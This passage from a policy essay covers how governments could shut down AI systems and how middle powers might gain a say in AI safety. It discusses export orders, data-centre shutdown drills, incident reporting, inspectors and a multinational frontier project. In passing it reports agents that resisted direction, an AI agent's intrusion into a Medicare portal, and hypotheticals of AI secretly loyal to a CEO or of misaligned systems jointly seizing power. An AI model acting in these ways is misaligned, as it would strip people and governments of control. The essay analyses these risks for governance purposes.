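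The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power is meant for removing a model from the market, and the Commission may first evaluate the model and talk to the developer, so it is poorly suited to an emergency that unfolds in hours. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lets national authorities give data centres binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, and set a deadline. This is closer to an emergency power, but the directive does not mention AI systems that resist control.

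California's frontier AI law requires reports but doesn't let the state order a shutdown. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The fastest known example of a government getting an AI system switched off is the US export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours. The US government did not need to find or enter any data centre, because it had authority over the company. Domestic ownership therefore helps a state to stop an AI system. A domestic developer helps more than a domestic data centre, because the developer can switch off every copy it runs, wherever the computers are, while an order to a data centre affects only the copies inside it.

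### Keeping public services running

The Medicare portal only published statistics, so Australia could have closed it for a week without much harm. A system that pays pensions or schedules operations is harder to do without. Suppose an AI agent processes 100,000 benefit claims a day, and the remaining staff can handle 10,000 by hand. A three-day shutdown would leave a backlog of 270,000 claims. If the agent could then process 120,000 a day, clearing the backlog alongside new claims would take about two weeks. The agency therefore needs to decide beforehand which claims its staff should handle first.

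A 2024 audit found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep operating, or to recover, after a major cyber incident, Information Age reported. The agency accepted the auditors' recommendations. The Australian Signals Directorate has since advised organisations defending against AI-enabled attacks to tolerate brief outages of their online services so that they can repair flaws quickly. In October the government took several of its websites down for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

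*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, recommends limiting in advance how much damage an AI system could do through its deployment context (where people use it), its affordances (the tools and resources it has) and its permissions (what it may do with them). For example, a benefits agency could let an AI agent prepare payments but require a person to release them. If the agent made mistakes, staff could reject the payments before any money left the agency. The Playbook also recommends threat modelling, deployment rules, emergency response plans, testing and monitoring. A government can do all of this for the systems it uses, even if a foreign company built them.

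ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology. This is partly right for public services, because a domestic model could take over if a foreign supplier had to withdraw its own. But if a government replaced all its foreign suppliers with one national model, a fault in that model could force it to suspend pensions, customs checks and hospital bookings at the same time. A domestic model is more useful as a second option, alongside enough trained staff to do the most urgent work without AI.

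### When the system is running abroad

A shutdown order applies to people and machines within the state's jurisdiction, but the AI system may be running in another country, or as copies in several countries. Switching off the copies at home would protect the services that depend on them from further mistakes, but copies abroad could still attack those services over the internet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, understands why the British government rejected a kill switch. According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), he thinks one country could not make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI providers. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch alone, but a less convincing one against having a switch at all, because other countries may need Britain to stop a system running on British soil.

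A month later the British government proposed a different power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Britain could enforce this against companies with staff, property or customers in the country, but it could not send inspectors into a laboratory in California if the company and the US government refused.

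Stopping every copy of a system that runs in several countries requires cooperation. Suppose a system is running in five countries, and each has a 90% chance of shutting down its copies within a day. If the chances are independent, there is only a 59% chance that all five will succeed. If preparation raises each country's chance to 99%, the chance that all five succeed rises to 95%. One unprepared country can leave copies running even if the other four shut theirs down, so each country has an interest in the others' preparations as well as its own.

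After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires them to notify other states of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Each state names a contact point that must be available at all times. A similar agreement for AI could require a developer to report an incident immediately to its own government and every affected government. The report would cover which system was involved, what it had done, whether it was still running and what signs others should look for. Governments would need a secure channel, because a report like OpenAI's may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

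Australia's rapid review was meant to inform work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Such standards would help governments compare reports, but governments also need to agree on who can request a shutdown, what evidence they must give and how soon the country receiving the request must answer. Otherwise, a government asked to shut down a system might wait for proof that the requesting country can't provide until the system has been stopped and examined. Rivals might also suspect each other of raising false alarms to disrupt a competitor, so practising the procedure together beforehand would help.

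### Do more domestic data centres help?

In December 2025, half a year before the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI (2025) launched a programme to support "sovereign AI infrastructure" in Australia, including a large AI campus built with the data centre company NEXTDC, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches nationwide AI initiative in Australia*. The campus gives Australian authorities more machines they can inspect and switch off, but it would have let them stop the agent in June only if the agent had been running there.

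More data centres also give a government more to watch. Each new one could host an agent that causes harm at home or in another country, and the government would be responsible for stopping it. If the government doesn't know which systems are running in a data centre, it may have to choose between leaving a dangerous one on and cutting the power to everything, including systems that hospitals and banks rely on. That choice becomes harder as more of the economy depends on the data centre.

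A new data centre lets a state stop more AI systems only if the operator can identify a particular system and shut it down separately, and if officials have the authority to order this at any hour. A government could require both before it approves the data centre. It could then test them once a year by picking a harmless AI system without warning and timing how long the operator takes to switch it off.

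## Does a country need AI of its own for its people to have a say?

A country that builds no AI can still have a say in how others build it if it has something that AI developers or their governments need, such as a large market, a supply of something scarce or the trust of two rivals. So far, middle powers have mostly tried to use such influence to secure access to AI, and only rarely to make it safer.

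### Whose control is human control?

"Human control" sounds like something humanity does together, but particular people always exercise it. Suppose engineers in San Francisco can correct and stop an AI system that schedules operations in Portuguese hospitals. The system is under human control, although nobody in Portugal has any control over it. A supporter of national AI could therefore object that human control is worth little to people who have no part in it, and argue:

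1. Only particular people can control an AI system.
2. Everyone else has to accept what those people decide.
3. A country's people can avoid this only if the country has its own AI.
4. So a country needs its own AI if its people are to have a say.

Someone has to be able to instruct an AI system and stop it. Not everyone ever has that ability, and sometimes nobody does. In early July 2026, OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents it was testing, so a Portuguese seat on its board would have given Portugal only a share of what little control OpenAI had.

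Everyone else has some power to refuse the result. In March 2019, after two crashes, Singapore and Australia suspended flights of Boeing's 737 MAX a day before the United States did, although neither country builds airliners. Portugal's health ministry could refuse a scheduling system in the same way. However, refusal works better against aircraft, which have to land somewhere, than against AI agents, which can reach a country's computers from abroad.

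In the worst case, nobody outside the leading company could restrain it. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the top American companies are only a few months apart, but that gap could make an enormous difference once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI might then be so far ahead that armies and police forces would need that same AI to defend themselves against it. The company could sell them AI that was secretly loyal to its chief executive, or keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

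This is a good reason to think it is not enough for some people to control AI. A company that could correct and stop its AI perfectly would have complete control of it, but everyone else would be at the company's mercy. The argument gives most countries little reason to build their own AI, though. In the same example, a national programme that was a year behind would soon be behind by what used to be ten years of progress, and could do little to protect anyone.

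Cotra considers keeping several companies equally capable, but this would leave each less time for safety and would be hard to arrange. The essay instead proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that they did both. The sales rule could give more people access to dangerous capabilities. The models would also presumably obey American law, so the Portuguese would gain a say only if their government helped write the rules or check compliance.

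Owning AI might not be enough to give people a say, even in a great power, because their country might not control the AI it owns. Cotra describes a future in which every army depends on AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to take power from both governments.

Even when a national AI system works as intended, officials and engineers control it. Other citizens have a say only through elections, courts and a free press, which they can also use to influence how their government uses foreign AI. The objection therefore shows that it matters who controls AI, but not that national ownership makes AI controllable or gives the public control.

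### Does capability buy influence?

A more modest argument for national AI is that a country that can build AI may have more influence over how others build it. Foreign developers take its experts seriously, and it can offer to slow down if they slow down too.

China is the best test case, because its models are only months behind the American ones. That capability has certainly given it a place in any negotiation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to secure safeguards against loss of control, but says this requires both the United States and China. However, Chinese competition has also made the American government less willing to restrain its own companies, as section 6 described, so some of China's influence over American AI has made that AI less safe.

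A middle power with a model a year behind the frontier would have much less to offer, because its promise to stop would matter little to those in the lead. Britain has no frontier developer, but has influenced American models by testing them and finding faults in their safeguards.

If the great powers came to treat their best models as military secrets, they could gain influence over middle powers, rather than the reverse. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, expects that they would then share the models only with countries that were useful to them and could protect the technology. Those countries would have to meet the great power's security conditions by running secure data centres, guarding the models' weights and enforcing export controls.

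### Access or safety?

Most strategies for middle powers aim at access. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four:

- *Specialise*: become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with chipmaking machines and Taiwan with chips.
- *Align*: commit to one superpower in return for privileged access, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States.
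- *Share*: pool money, rules and bargaining power with other countries, as the EU does.
- *Hedge*: combine several suppliers and build only what is essential. Japan, for example, uses American chips and cloud services but invests in Japanese-language models for its government.

Chatham House makes twelve recommendations, three for each strategy, and none is to ask foreign developers for safer models. The closest is that aligned countries should keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign AI, so that those countries can leave if the terms get worse. The same staff could also find out whether a model resists correction.

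The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, also puts access first. Its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026) argues that self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow for most countries, and that states have to balance control, access to the best AI and consistent policies. It lists seven ways to gain more choice, beginning with access to frontier models and computing power. Another is to pool a country's demand for AI so that it can shape the market. The paper presents this as a way to compete with other countries for access, though a government could also use it to insist on safer models.

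Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, tells other countries to rely on American technology. In a post quoted in *Competing Views of Sovereignty*, he says that if forty governments each promised a sovereign cloud and a sovereign model, they would achieve only "synchronized mediocrity". *Competing Views of Sovereignty* notes that the United States argues the opposite about steel, where its own industry is weak. Helberg is probably right that forty copies would waste a lot of money. But a country that followed his advice would depend on American companies and officials for both access and safety, and in June 2026 it would have lost access without warning.

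British ministers also wanted access, but they drew a different lesson from the events of June. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that Britain needs "chips on the table" to obtain what others make, and that these bargaining chips need not be related to AI.

### Partnership or capture?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, wants the United States and its allies to depend on each other. Leicht argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that mutual dependence must hold alliances together because shared values and strategic logic have failed to do so. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the goal is a supply chain in which America and the middle powers each do what they are good at. In industry, this would mean running American models in European factories. If a German toolmaker's knowledge made an American model much more valuable,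 the American company would have a reason not to cut Germany off.

In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra argues that the larger share of the profit goes to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on each side's alternatives. A factory that has built its work around one model, running on the supplier's computers, can't easily switch. A contract would not protect it for long, because circumstances change and such contracts are rarely enforceable. European businesses came to depend on American search engines and app stores in the same way. They expected fair terms, but the app stores had more bargaining power because there were only two of them and two million apps.

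Caffarra has the better argument as long as open-weight models are good enough for most factories, because these models give Europe an alternative it would be foolish to give up. If the best American models pulled far ahead, that alternative would be less useful and Leicht's bargain would look more attractive.

Both argue mainly about money and access, but being able to leave a supplier also matters for safety. A manufacturer that can't switch to another model may have to keep using a faulty one while the supplier looks for the cause.

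Adopting AI quickly carries a similar risk. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) says that middle powers can compete and even lead in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. A country that did this well could become an important customer. But if it also dismissed the staff who used to do the work, it would find it harder to refuse a faulty model, which is how passive loss of control begins.

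### Europe 2031 and its critics

*Europe 2031* (2026), a fictional scenario by a group of AI researchers and investors, describes Europe's decline over five years as it falls behind in AI. It came out on 11 June 2026, the day before the American export order. According to *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026), the scenario had placed such a cut-off in 2029.

To avoid this future, *Europe 2031* recommends building huge data centres in Europe with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to their models. Unusually among these strategies, it also recommends a coalition of middle powers that would use its joint leverage to secure access "or to demand safer, more reliable models". It suggests that the coalition's most important role could be mediating between the United States and China.

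Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, doubts that the bargain would work. According to *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, the plan would raise Europe's computing capacity for AI from about 2 gigawatts to 55. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. Coalition members would also compete with each other for the same chips and investment. And in the scenario itself, the United States halves Europe's supply of computing power as a routine response to a shortage. Kaltheuner concludes that Europe would have no real guarantee if Washington kept its promise only when it had nothing to lose by doing so.

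Kaltheuner also argues that access to AI does not bring the power to shape it. Even if the plan succeeded, others would decide how safe the models were and whether Europeans could audit them independently. One reason to expect this is that if Europe offers sites for data centres in return for access, it can't offer the same sites again in return for safety. It would have to ask for both at once, and a government that is desperate for access will be tempted to drop its demand for safety.

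In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the Belgian author Jo Caudron argues that Europe should leave the AI race and concentrate on using AI well, together with countries such as Canada and Japan. He compares frontier models to a Ferrari in Paris, where buses and cargo bikes would be more useful. He argues that companies and governments can do most everyday tasks with less powerful open-weight models. He adds that American systems remain under American law wherever they run, so nobody can guarantee access to them.

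Caudron's strategy avoids making concessions in return for access, and a country that chose modest models would probably find them easier to supervise. But the strategy gives Europe little influence over the models it declines to use. A country that leaves the race still needs some way to influence those who stay in it, because their models can affect it anyway. OpenAI's agent could have entered the Medicare portal even if no Australian had ever bought anything from OpenAI.

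### Scarce supplies

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $380 million. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* says ASML's monopoly gives the Netherlands an effective veto over one irreplaceable part of the supply chain, and more influence over AI than many countries with far larger industrial programmes.

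The veto has been much less useful in practice. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, says that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and brought it more American pressure. The United States can retaliate in trade, finance and military protection, where the Dutch have no comparable strength. Dezernat Zukunft, a German research institute, adds that ASML depends on American supplies.

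A country may still benefit from controlling a scarce supply. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares four futures that differ in how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. It finds that controlling such a bottleneck is valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

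The United Arab Emirates had the clearest success. It used its money and energy as leverage to get more chips, negotiating an exception to American export limits. The Trump administration dropped the previous rules partly to make the deal possible. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht called this the only serious example of AI diplomacy by a middle power until then.

A country could use a bottleneck for safety instead. For example, the Netherlands could license new machines only if the chips they make go to companies that accept independent inspection. This would take years to have much effect, because existing factories could keep making chips and existing chips could keep running AI. It would also invite the retaliation that the Netherlands has so far been unable to resist.

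### Market rules

Of all these routes, market rules have done the most for safety. The EU has no leading frontier developer, but its AI Act applies to American companies that sell there. The European Commission can demand access to their models and fine them (see section 7), and companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised to report serious incidents within days. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe would gain more from sound regulation and adopting good foreign products than from developing its own AI.

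It is too early to say how much safer these rules have made the models, because fines have been possible only since August 2026. Enforcing the rules also depends on Europe's willingness to do without a product. A government that has told voters their economy will collapse without the latest American model will find it hard to ban that model. Reliable alternatives, even less capable ones, can therefore help Europe enforce its rules.

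### Negotiating together

One country's threat may be too small to matter, but several countries could combine theirs. *The Future’s Not Set* discusses a proposal for a coalition that would bargain for access to frontier AI. Its members would include the Netherlands (chipmaking machines), South Korea (memory chips), Japan (semiconductor equipment), Canada and Norway (energy), and Britain (security experts). They could later build their own AI if the coalition held together. If it broke up, they would have lost far less than on a failed frontier project.

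The United States could try to break up such a bloc by offering one member a better deal. Britain, for example, might choose guaranteed access for itself over a common position with Canada. Europe has also gained little so far from negotiating as a bloc. Its request for a promise of continued access (section 3) was unsuccessful.

Negotiations about safety have also achieved little. In a March report on AI governance, Chatham House (2026) calls coordination nearly impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises governments to prepare for a crisis caused by AI, which might make them more willing to cooperate afterwards. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen without agreeing on anything significant, according to Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). Rachman expects American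 and Chinese dominance of AI to make smaller countries more dependent.

The Medicare intrusion suggests that a coalition could usefully ask for prompt incident reports. These would burden an AI company much less than guaranteeing access to its best model, and every member would benefit. The US government might also resist this request less, because it would not have to give up its power over exports.

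### Checking other countries' promises

Middle powers may be most useful to the great powers as inspectors. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training models above a certain size. Neither would let the other's officials inspect its data centres freely or believe the other's own reports. They might accept a team from Singapore and Switzerland that could check records of how the chips had been used and report only whether each side had kept its promise. Credible inspectors could ease the trust dilemma described in section 4 by giving each side better reason to believe that the other was keeping to the limit.

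The inspectors would need technical skill, secure equipment and the trust of both sides, but they would not need a frontier model. A country with its own frontier programme might even be less suitable as an inspector, because it could benefit from what it saw or from a pause that did not apply to it.

This route is still being researched. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million in grants for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe, including by using their leverage and helping the great powers coordinate. But inspectors will have no agreement to check until the great powers accept limits on what they build.

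### A jointly owned frontier project

Middle powers could also build frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford, argues that they could pool enough computing power to produce a frontier model within a few years, though they would probably need much more investment to keep up afterwards. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

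Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years. The main items are these:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including the cost of hiring them away from American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
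| Computing power until the new data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The EU, Canada and Australia would probably have to start without Britain, Japan and South Korea, which depend more on American goodwill. The United States could refuse to sell chips to the project's members, so they would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials. That would use up their best leverage to keep the project going. Leicht thinks a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind would be pointless as a response to being cut off, and doubts that governments will ever pay for the full version.

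No middle power has built frontier AI of its own so far. Companies in these countries have begun to combine across borders, and Fortune (2026) presented a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as a sign of a growing counterweight to the United States and China, but neither company is close to the frontier.

Shared ownership would give several governments a real say, since each could vote on how the project trained and released its models. It would not by itself make those models easier to control. Leicht's plan copies the methods and structure of the leading American companies, because only that approach has produced frontier models. The project would therefore face the same technical problem of controlling its models, which those companies haven't solved, and its budget has no item specifically for safety research.

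Before paying, the governments could change that by reserving some of the money and computing power for safety and agreeing that any member may delay a release until independent testers have finished. This power to delay would slow the project, which Leicht wants to avoid, and only full members would have it. Other countries could buy guaranteed access but not full voting rights, so most of the world's people would still have no say in how the project built its AI.
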